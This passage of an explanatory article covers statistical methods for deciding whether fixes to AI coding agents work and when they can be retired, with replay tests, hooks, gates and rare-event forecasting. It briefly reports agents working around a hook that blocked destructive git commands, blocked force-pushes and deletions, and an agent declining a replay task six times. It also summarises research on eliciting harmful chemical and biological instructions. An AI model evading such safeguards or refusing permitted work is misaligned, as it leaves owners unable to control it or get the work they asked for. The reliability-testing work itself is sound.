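| Jelinski-Moranda | Perfectly removes one of a fixed number of equal faults | 0% |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Replaces the rate with a new random one, usually lower | Too few failures for a stable fit |

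The Jelinski-Moranda model estimates a current rate of zero because it fits the record best with exactly five faults, all now removed. With a sixth fault, the record would be about a tenth as likely, which isn't enough to rule one out, and the current rate would be 0.28%. An owner who reported only the best fit would be claiming that the mistake can never happen again, based on the assumption that every correction was perfect.

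It is hard to choose between reliability growth models from past results. The Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering data, argues that there isn't enough reliability data to show that any of the many proposed models consistently predicts better than the others. The choice matters most for the strictest targets, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, includes growth models among the methods that usually can't demonstrate very high dependability.

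None of these models can be fitted to a record with no failures. Under the power law, the probability of a clean record is e^(−*λT*^β), which is highest when *λ* is zero, whatever the value of *β*. The best fit is therefore an error rate of zero, which gives no information about the trend. One failure hardly helps, since the correction for small samples multiplies the estimate of *β* by zero. So for a rare and serious mistake, which the owner may have seen only once, growth models add nothing to the zero-failure bound. The owner could pool it with milder mistakes to get enough failures for a fit, but the trend would mostly describe the milder ones.

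### Growth models applied to AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that engineers can apply growth models to AI if they count retraining, a policy change or a tighter permission as a repair. Their example uses 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted a steady monthly change in disengagements per mile for each company:

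| Company | Disengagements | Estimated change per month | Clear trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | No |

At these rates, Cruise's disengagements per mile would fall by 58% in a year and Pony AI's by 83%. Waymo's improvement was borderline before Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error, and indistinguishable from no change afterward. They widened it because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently at the fitted rate. An agent's failures may also cluster, for example when one bad session produces several, so its owner should check for this extra variation too.

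Fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean safer driving, because a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. The fit also doesn't account for differences between vehicles, and changes in routes could have produced some of the trends.

Pan and colleagues say that a comparable analysis of agents would need long-term field records that link failures to exposure, software versions and repairs, and that such records are still missing. Controlled tests can show how agents fail, but they can't produce a growth curve for agents in daily use.

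Agents also may not fit these models' assumptions about change. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that established software reliability methods assume changes in behavior have interpretable causes, whereas a language model can respond very differently to the same input in a different context. Monitoring software may then mistake a real decline for normal variation. This objection applies more strongly to extending the curve into the future than to using it to summarize the past. A provider's next model isn't part of the owner's series of corrections, so there is no reason to expect it to fall on the same curve.

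The National Research Council raises a similar objection even for military hardware. If engineers fix the failures a system had in cold weather and then test it in heat, its measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. The council accepts reliability growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. But it doesn't support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that they can't predict beyond the very near future.

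### How much a fix removes

*Fix effectiveness* is the fraction by which a fix lowers the rate of the failure it targets. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) says that a fix rarely eliminates a type of failure. Its example is an average effectiveness of 0.70, which leaves 30% of the original rate. It also says that effectiveness varies by technical area. According to the National Research Council, engineers usually base the value on expert judgment or historical data.

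There is no established average for how effective fixes to agents are. In the email-deletion test described earlier, restating the rule cut unapproved deletions from 30 sessions in 100 to 13, an effectiveness of 57%. Owners have reason to be especially careful when they ask an agent to write the fix. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to repair faults in running applications, then checked whether each repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The best setup passed 64.3% of the time. Some of the failed repairs were incomplete, and others damaged something else.

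An average reduction of 70% in the rate of a mistake can come from very different sets of fixes. Suppose an agent used to make a mistake at 5% of opportunities. If every fix removes 70% of the rate, the agent still makes the mistake at 1.5% of opportunities and has a 22% chance of getting through 100 of them without failing. If instead 70% of fixes work completely and the rest do nothing, a fix followed by 100 opportunities without a failure has only a 0.25% chance of being one that did nothing. The average is therefore more useful for predicting an agent's total failure rate than for judging a single fix.

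The AMSAA projection method estimates that total after a round of fixes. It adds the failures that the owner chose not to fix, the remainder of those they fixed, and the types of failure that haven't appeared yet:

projected rate = *A* + (1 − *d*)(*B* − *h*) + *h*

Here *A* is the rate of failures left unfixed, *B* is the rate of all fixable failures before the fixes, *d* is the average fix effectiveness, and *h* is the rate at which new fixable types are still appearing. *B* − *h* is the rate of failures of the types already seen, which are the only ones the fixes can have reduced.

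For example, suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 tasks. Four failures are of types the owner decides not to fix, so *A* is 0.4%. The other 16 belong to ten types that the owner then fixes, so *B* is 1.6%. To estimate *h*, the owner fits a power law to the *first* appearance of each of these ten types. If *β* is 0.5, *h* is 10 × 0.5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the fixes have an effectiveness of 0.7, the projected failure rate is 0.4% + 0.3 × (1.6% − 0.5%) + 0.5%, or about 1.2%, down from 2%.

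An owner who forgot about the unseen types of failure would calculate 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.6%, or 0.88%. The Department of Defense calls the corresponding reliability the *growth potential*. It is the highest reliability possible, reached when testing has found every fixable type of failure and the owner has fixed them all. Leaving out the unseen types means assuming that this has already happened.

A projection can also replace a smooth growth curve that doesn't fit. If changes between versions have spoiled the fit, CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) advises against using the curve to assess the latest version. It suggests a projection model, which the timing and varying success of fixes don't distort in the same way. But a projection is only as accurate as its effectiveness figure. In the example, an effectiveness of 0.4 instead of 0.7 would raise the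 projected rate to about 1.6%.

The figure should also come from testing the correction that the agent will keep. The Department of Defense warns that a temporary fix may improve test results, but the permanent one that replaces it needs its own test. Similarly, if an owner replaces a tested rule with retraining, the retrained agent needs its own test. Making many fixes at once after testing ends is also risky, because nobody sees which ones failed or caused new problems.

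### How long to test after a failure

Littlewood and Wright do not count a fix as an improvement, but they still count the demands and failures that came before it. They calculate in advance how many demands the system must face in total to pass, for each possible number of failures.

They propose two versions of the rule. One requires high confidence that the error rate is below a limit. The other requires a high probability that the next batch of demands will all be clean. Applied to an agent, with settings that make the two start at the same length, they give these totals:

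| Failures so far | Total for 95% confidence in a rate below 1% | Total for a 95% chance that the next 15 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 | about 605 |
| 2 | 628 | about 910 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 1,830 |

Under the confidence rule, an agent that fails at opportunity 100 needs another 373 clean opportunities, while one that fails at opportunity 250 needs only 223. After a failure at opportunity 174, the agent needs 299 more, the same number as in the original test. Restarting with 299 is therefore too lenient after an earlier failure and stricter than the rule requires after a later one.

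Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems because under it every failure, however late, makes the next test longer. In their reactor example, one failure raises the total number of demands from 4,602 to 6,635 under the confidence rule and to 9,229 under the prediction rule. They also think a prediction is more relevant to regulators, who want to know whether the system will work when needed.

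The agent with five losses in 1,000 opportunities hasn't yet passed either version. It needs another 49 opportunities without a loss to pass the confidence rule, although its run of 550 without one would easily satisfy an owner who restarted the count after each loss.

The rules don't account for harmful fixes, which matter more for agents than for reactor software because rewording one of an agent's instructions can affect many behaviors at once. Under the confidence rule, an agent that hasn't improved also gets more than one chance to pass, as it would if a demonstration test were extended after a failure.

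### Whether the record survives a model upgrade

Suppose the git owner has 300 clean opportunities from before a model upgrade and 40 from after it. Restarting the count at the upgrade gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the error rate. Counting all 340 equally gives 0.9%, and counting each old opportunity as half a new one gives 1.6%.

The argument for restarting the count after a change is that the earlier evidence came from a different system. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration in use, and that evidence expires when the agent's model, tools or source documents change. The Department of Defense would restart a growth curve only if the test environment is different enough to introduce new types of failure, or the engineering effort amounts to a new program. Replacing the model that chooses an agent's commands could easily introduce new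 types of failure, whereas fixing a typo in its instructions probably wouldn't. Any restart should apply only to the count of successes. The old failures still show which situations are difficult, and discarding them would make the new version look better than the evidence justifies.

It makes sense to keep the count when the upgrade can't affect what prevents the mistake. A file permission that stops the agent from altering the notes will stop the new model too. Regulators sometimes accept a broader version of this argument. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and a US approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But such claims can be wrong. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would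 be no more demanding. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines how to combine such claims of improvement with statistical evidence when certifying critical systems.

Discounting is a compromise, but a weight of one half is a guess. Littlewood and colleagues instead ask how confident the assessor is that the new system is no worse than the old one, then calculate the highest chance of failure consistent with that confidence. Suppose the git owner is 95% sure that the old error rate was below 1%, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. Before any new evidence, the chance of failure at the next opportunity could be as high as 16%. After 10 clean opportunities the worst case is 1.6%, and after 40 it is 1.1%. The worst case falls quickly at first because a very bad new model would soon fail.

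This worst case never falls below 1%, however many clean opportunities follow, because the owner claimed nothing stronger about the old agent. To get below 1%, the owner needs a reason to think the old error rate may have been exactly zero. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old failure rate was below 0.1% and thinks there is a 50% chance that it was zero. If the assessor is also 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the worst case falls to 0.036% after 1,000 clean tests and 0.0037% after 10,000.

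The 90% is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that confidence should be above 50% after ordinary bug fixing, because programmers improve software more often than they damage it, and much higher if someone only adds a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. Replacing the model is neither kind of change. In the comparison of commercial models mentioned earlier, upgrades made performance reliably worse on up to 8.3% of test items, so 90% may be reasonable for an average behavior, but it could be too high for a mistake that the old model avoided only because of a carefully worded rule.

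When the target failure rate is very low, cautiously carrying over old evidence can take more testing than starting again. In another example from the same paper, with 90% confidence in the new system, 100,000 tests without a failure are needed to bring the worst-case chance of failure down to 0.0114%. An ordinary zero-failure test needs only about 40,000 to show a rate below that with 99% confidence.

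## What can be done when the required wait is too long?

Suppose a company needs its agent to lose unsaved work less than once in a million opportunities. This requirement is reasonable if its customers create a million opportunities a day, because the agent could still fail about once a day. Showing that the agent meets it at 95% confidence takes about three million opportunities in a row without a loss. At the git owner's rate of 20 opportunities a month, that would take 12,500 years.

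### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

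In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

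Repairing faults along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to failure data from six programs. For one program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted the required failure rate, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6 times, while the total testing time grew nearly 12 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the risk by less.

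### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the US were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

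Waymo's fleet could now cover those 275 million miles in under three years, at the two million miles a week that US regulators cited in 2025. But the software would change many times in that period, so the miles would be split among many versions. The test is also hard to pass. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, and after one death the requirement rises to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 85 years at Waymo's 2025 pace.

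Safety engineers were still discussing the paper in December 2025. In a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the paper cites neither of the 1993 papers, and quoted Koopman, who considers it dated because of later work on the limits of such calculations. In a reply that Jones (2025) quotes under the same title, Strigini defended the paper's conclusion, but only for someone whose sole evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Other kinds of evidence can shorten the wait, but each requires an extra assumption.

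### Creating more opportunities

Butler and Finelli noted one exception to their argument. Engineers can demonstrate even extreme reliability if a system rarely receives an input and each input can be tested quickly. With tests that take a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets their airliner requirement would take 1.1 million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. The exception didn't help with flight controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second.

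Many agents are more like the monthly system. If a replay of the git incident takes ten minutes and the owner runs 20 at a time, 299 replays take two and a half hours instead of 15 months. At the same pace, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about a day.

Relying on replays requires the extra assumption that they resemble real use. If the replays leave out 2% of real situations and the agent always fails in those, its error rate is at least 2%, however many replays it passes. Once the upper bound on the error rate calculated from the replays is well below the share of situations they leave out, running more of them wastes money.

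The owner can estimate the share of real situations that the replays leave out by comparing the replays with situations from the log, which can predate the correction. If 149 randomly chosen situations all have a close counterpart among the replays, the share left out is below 2%, with 95% confidence. However, the owner has to judge what counts as a close counterpart, and may not know which details matter.

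### Counting attempts instead of losses

A *precursor* is an event that comes before a harmful one and happens more often, such as an attempt that a hook blocks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi counted precursors in 74 session transcripts covering less than four weeks. Besides the four force-pushes, the agents issued 19 recursive deletion commands, which erase a folder and everything in it. The hook blocked 13 of them. Some of the 19 may have been harmless, since the same command is also used to delete temporary files.

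With a hook in place, the rate of lost work from hard resets is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that the hook misses. Suppose the agent tries a hard reset ten times in 500 opportunities, and the owner also tests the hook on 150 varied reset commands, all of which it blocks. If we split the 5% allowance for error evenly between the two estimates, the attempt rate is below 3.7% and the share missed is below 2.5%, so the rate of lost work is below 0.09%. Without the counts of attempts and blocks, 500 opportunities with no loss would show only that the rate is below 0.6%.

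This works only if the link between attempts and losses is stable. If an agent starts using a form of the command that the hook doesn't recognize, the log will record fewer attempts even as losses increase. This is a realistic worry because Claude usually worked around the restriction in the incidents Anthropic reported. The owner should also count losses directly, for example by comparing the files before and after each session.

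### Extrapolating from the model's own probabilities

A model that gives no bad answers in testing may still have come close. Researchers can calculate from its token probabilities how likely a particular bad answer was, even if it never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures too rare to show up in a test:

1. For each test query, calculate the probability *p* that the model gives the bad output, or estimate it by sampling many answers.
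2. Convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

The straight line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

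Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with queries designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

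The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test queries include the kinds that will be most dangerous in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic. The test forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

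A rare kind of prompt can cause such an error. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, while ten billion real prompts will include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, which they designed to include rare, risky cases, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. For people who extrapolate anyway, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks to choose in advance, including whether the curve fits and whether the result changes with the cutoff for the highest scores.

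Another approach is to make the failure more common and then correct the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the original model and repeatedly shifted their sampling to the unfinished answers that looked most likely to end in the failure.

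Even an accurate estimate for one query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways. For one question, the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. The researchers could still predict the worst case among queries they hadn't measured, but those queries closely resembled the measured ones, because they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 questions between the two groups.

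Few agent owners can use these methods yet. Angell and colleagues' version needs the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't release. They also tested it only on single questions and answers, whereas a hard reset comes at the end of many steps, any of which could have gone differently.

### Blocking the mistake with a check

An executable check can replace the wait if it makes the mistake impossible. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on simulated airline customer service. The agent had a written policy, but its tools would carry out any properly formed request, including a cancellation that the policy prohibited. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state without triggering an error message.

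Reddy and colleagues added four "gates", small programs that read each proposed change and the current database, then allow the change or reject it with a reason. They ran 50 tasks with an old, inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, and with the more capable GPT-5.2:

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, five attempts per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
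| GPT-4o mini, chance of solving a task five times out of five | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, five attempts per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates blocked something in 33% of GPT-4o mini's attempts and 17% of GPT-5.2's, so even the better model would sometimes have broken the rules without them. A block didn't always lead to a successful attempt. On one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same policy and tasks they wrote them for, so the gains could be smaller elsewhere.

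The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 and mostly stopped changes that the agent should have made. An owner who counts blocks as precursors would need to remove such false alarms first.

The 161 correct blocks show that the cancellation gate rarely stops a legitimate request, but not how many forbidden cancellations it let through, which the owner needs to know before they stop waiting. A gate can also fail to run. Reddy and colleagues designed theirs to allow the action if the gate crashes, which keeps the agent working but means a forbidden action could go through unchecked.

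So the owner has to ask whether the check covers every way the agent can make the mistake, instead of how long the agent has gone without making it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's git hook missed commands with a flag between `git` and `reset`. Another check in the same repository looked for private information. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file but included it in the log entry describing the removal, and the check didn't search there.

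A check like this gives the same answer to the same command every time, so the owner needs to test each command only once. Testing several hundred variants, with flags, shortcuts and scripts that call git indirectly, takes seconds. But these tests cover only the variants someone thought of. Protecting the files is safer than trying to recognize dangerous commands. If, before every command, the system copies the folder to a place the agent can't write to, the owner can recover the notes whichever command erased them. The owner then has to test whether the copying works, which is much easier than testing every command an agent might write.

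### Combining weak evidence

An owner will often have several of these kinds of evidence, none of them convincing alone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a correction doesn't work, and that the replays, the log of attempts and a review of the hook would each miss the problem 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. When none of them shows a problem, the chance that the correction doesn't work falls from 30% to 0.3%.

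Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three share a flaw that would hide the problem, such as relying on the same list of dangerous commands. The chance that the correction doesn't work is then 2.4%, seven times as high. More evidence with the same flaw can't bring that chance below 2.1%.

Aircraft designers hoped to use the same multiplication to reach extreme reliability. Separate teams would write three versions of a program, and the system would follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

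A shared flaw is also hard to detect by waiting. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but not high enough for the most critical software.

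The git owner can use checks that would fail for different reasons. Comparing the files before and after a session doesn't depend on a list of commands, and a colleague who hasn't seen the hook may think of replays that its author would not. Deliberately causing a loss in an unusual way, such as with a script that overwrites the file, will show which checks detect it. If none do, they share a flaw, and their agreement that the correction worked is little stronger evidence than the result of one check alone.

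## When can a correction be retired?

Suppose the git owner's agent has gone 299 opportunities in a row without losing any text, all with the hook in place. That run is evidence only about the agent and the hook together, so it doesn't show whether the agent would lose text if the hook were removed.

*Retirement* means removing a correction because it is no longer necessary. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agent would make the mistake without the correction. A hook's log of blocked attempts gives some idea of that rate, but a written rule produces no such record. An agent that obeys the rule looks the same as one that would have avoided the mistake anyway, so to find out whether the rule is still necessary, someone has to run the agent without it.

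### Why rule files keep growing

Owners add corrections much faster than they remove them. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, the total rule text grew 3.5-fold in 18 days, from 4,921 words to 17,366. A limit on the length of the main instruction file didn't stop this, because rules moved into other files that the agent loads for particular tasks. Two days after the peak, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged repeated rules and shortened explanations, which cut the total by 32%. The total then grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

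*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked nearly 250,000 instructions in 1,867 public code repositories and found the same pattern. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded history. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. After these rewrites, files grew faster than before.

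Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there and are afraid to delete it. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it, whereas the oldest would have been the most likely to be deleted if maintainers were removing outdated instructions. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. In an experiment that supports this explanation, AI maintainers revised prompts over 51 rounds, in tasks where the researcher knew the shortest sufficient prompt. Without notes, they ended up with prompts about three times as long as necessary. When they could record the reason for each instruction, the prompts were 1.4% longer than necessary and worked equally well.

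Removing rules without knowing why they were added can do damage. In 11 real repositories, mass rewrites removed about three quarters of the instructions, and the share of instructions that agents satisfied in test tasks fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. An AI maintainer given the reasons for the rules, reconstructed from each project's history, removed far fewer instructions, and the share rose to 44.2%. The test was small, with one run per repository. Chakrabarti also advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

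### What an unnecessary correction costs

The most obvious drawback of a stored rule is that the model has to read it at every step. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM system that turns an agent's past runs into short guidelines. They tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 of its guidelines raised the number of tokens per task by 78%, but it also raised the share of tasks solved from 79.8% to 89.3%, so the guidelines were probably worth the extra tokens. The weaker model gpt-oss-120b solved more tasks with a selection of about 29 guidelines (55.4%) than with all 199 of its guidelines (51.2%).

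Long contexts also make each new rule less effective. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), adding a rule raised compliance by 37 to 42 percentage points when the model gave one short answer, but the same rule raised it by only 7 to 28 points in a realistic coding session of 15,000 to 40,000 tokens. Most of that session was tool descriptions and history, so removing old rules would recover only some of the loss. Outdated entries do more harm than irrelevant ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated statement in the context with an old version of the relevant fact made both tested models less accurate, even though the context also contained the current version.

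Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites mixed evidence on instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files raised token costs by more than 20% without consistently helping agents solve tasks. But McMillan compared 1,650 sessions and found no significant effect of a file's length on how well agents followed it.

Some corrections cause new failures. To stop agents from editing old copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a background job that synchronized the repository every few minutes. The job set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times while agents were working, sometimes causing file conflicts mid-session.

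### Replaying five old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether five corrections were still necessary. Each test used two copies of the repository, one as it was just before the fix and one with only the fix added. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, did the original task three times in each copy. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

| Past failure | Correction | Failures without it | Failures with it |
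|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing notes with a hard reset | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

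The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. This suggests that some corrections outlast the mistakes they were meant to prevent, but only the reversed-decision task tested this directly, by removing a written rule and still putting the agent in the situation the rule was for. The cover-letter task left a written ban on em-dashes in place in both copies and removed only the backup. In the git replays described earlier, the hook had nothing to block.

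Even there, three runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 63% on the error rate. But three runs can be enough to show that a correction is still needed. In all three runs without the check, the agent left old counts in the documentation, which puts its error rate without the check above 37% with 95% confidence.

The fifth task failed because the agent declined it all six times. The repository had a rule to put off nonessential work when a deadline was near, and the agent read the real date from the computer's clock, which made deadlines in the old files look imminent. This problem could affect any replay, and setting the clock back to the date of the original incident would prevent it.

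Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, used em-dashes in 2 of the 12 letters they wrote between them, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in their combined 12. If all four models were equally likely to use em-dashes, a split like this would still happen about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence of improvement. On the time-estimate task, Sonnet 4.5 overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

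### When the agent fails either way

The time-estimate rule made no difference on Sonnet 4.5. A correction can make no difference because the agent has stopped making the mistake or because the correction doesn't work, so this result doesn't show that the model no longer needed help. If the agent has stopped making the mistake, the owner can retire the correction. If the correction doesn't work, the owner can also delete it, but has to replace it with something better and keep the mistake on the list of open problems.

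Some published methods retire a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks, when the agent scores about the same with and without it. This rule can confuse skills the model no longer needs with skills that don't work. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,251 skills. With one task per skill, such a rule removed more than half of the skills for which the model failed with and without the skill, under each of four models. Wang, Yao and colleagues instead retire a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it. When they judged the skills on one task and checked the verdict on another, the first rule removed 45% of the skills that didn't work and theirs removed 14%.

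A high score without the skill can also mean that the test was too easy. They therefore trust such a score only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task, and nearly half of the high scores failed this check. The git owner could likewise run the replays on the older model that erased the notes. If the older model still fails and the new one doesn't, the replays probably contain the trigger, and the new model has probably improved.

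Whether the better rule helps in practice is less certain. On a benchmark of 81 tasks, deleting the 18 skills it retired had no detectable effect on the average score, but neither did deleting the 31 that the older rule retired. Deleting every skill lowered the average by 19 points, so the benchmark could detect large losses. A pass mark of 80% is also far too low for a dangerous mistake, since an agent could pass while failing one time in five.

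### A retirement rule based on costs

How low the error rate needs to be depends on what a failure costs and what the correction costs. An owner should remove a correction when:

exposure × error rate without it × loss per failure < cost of keeping it

The burden of keeping a correction includes tokens, false alarms and the time people spend maintaining it. The formula applies only if the correction prevents every failure. If it prevents only some, the owner should use the difference between the error rates with and without it.

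Suppose the situation arises 20 times a week and the correction costs $5 a week to keep. If each failure costs $2, the agent can fail at up to 12.5% of opportunities, or 2.5 times a week, before removing the correction loses money. If each failure costs $500, the limit is 0.05%, or one failure every 100 weeks. The number of clean trials without the correction then depends on whether the owner compares this limit with the upper confidence bound or with the average error rate under a uniform prior:

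| Loss per failure | Highest acceptable error rate | Trials for the 95% upper bound | Trials for the average | Cost of the longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 12.5% | 23 | 7 | $3 |
| $20 | 1.25% | 239 | 79 | $28 |
| $100 | 0.25% | 1,197 | 399 | $142 |
| $500 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 1,999 | $709 |

The last column uses the price of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, about 12 cents each. For a $500 loss, the test would cost as much as keeping the correction for nearly three years. The owner will probably change models long before then and have to test again, so keeping the correction makes more sense. For a $2 loss, the test pays for itself within a week.

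If losses add up, the average error rate is the right one to use, because the expected loss is the exposure times the average error rate times the loss per failure. The extra caution of using the upper bound is hardly worth its cost when the loss is $2. An agent that fails a quarter of the time has a 13% chance of passing seven trials, but retiring its correction would then cost only $5 a week more than keeping it, until the owner noticed and restored the correction.

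The upper bound is better when a failure would be hard to notice or impossible to undo, or when the owner couldn't tolerate even one. The average also depends heavily on the prior. For the $500 loss, using the average takes 1,000 trials with the Jeffreys prior and 1,999 with the uniform prior. It takes about 4,000 if the owner starts from the uniform prior and also counts the original failure, at the 40th opportunity, against the current model.

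### Comparing retirement rules

Few owners do this calculation. The rules that people use or propose are simpler. Their weaknesses appear when the trigger is rare, arising about four times a year, or when the task mix changes, as it did when cherry-picks grew from 5% to half of the git owner's opportunities.

| Retirement rule | Rare trigger | Changed task mix |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Often removes the correction before the trigger arises | Takes no account of it |
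| Expiry after disuse | Same problem | Removes corrections for work that has paused |
| Number of clean opportunities | Takes years | Can pass on common tasks alone |
| Number per task type | Takes even longer | Works if each type's error rate is stable |
| Re-test at each model upgrade | Works if the replays include the trigger | Works if the owner updates the replays |
| Staged removal with monitoring | Limits the damage but produces little evidence | Notices a change only while monitoring continues |

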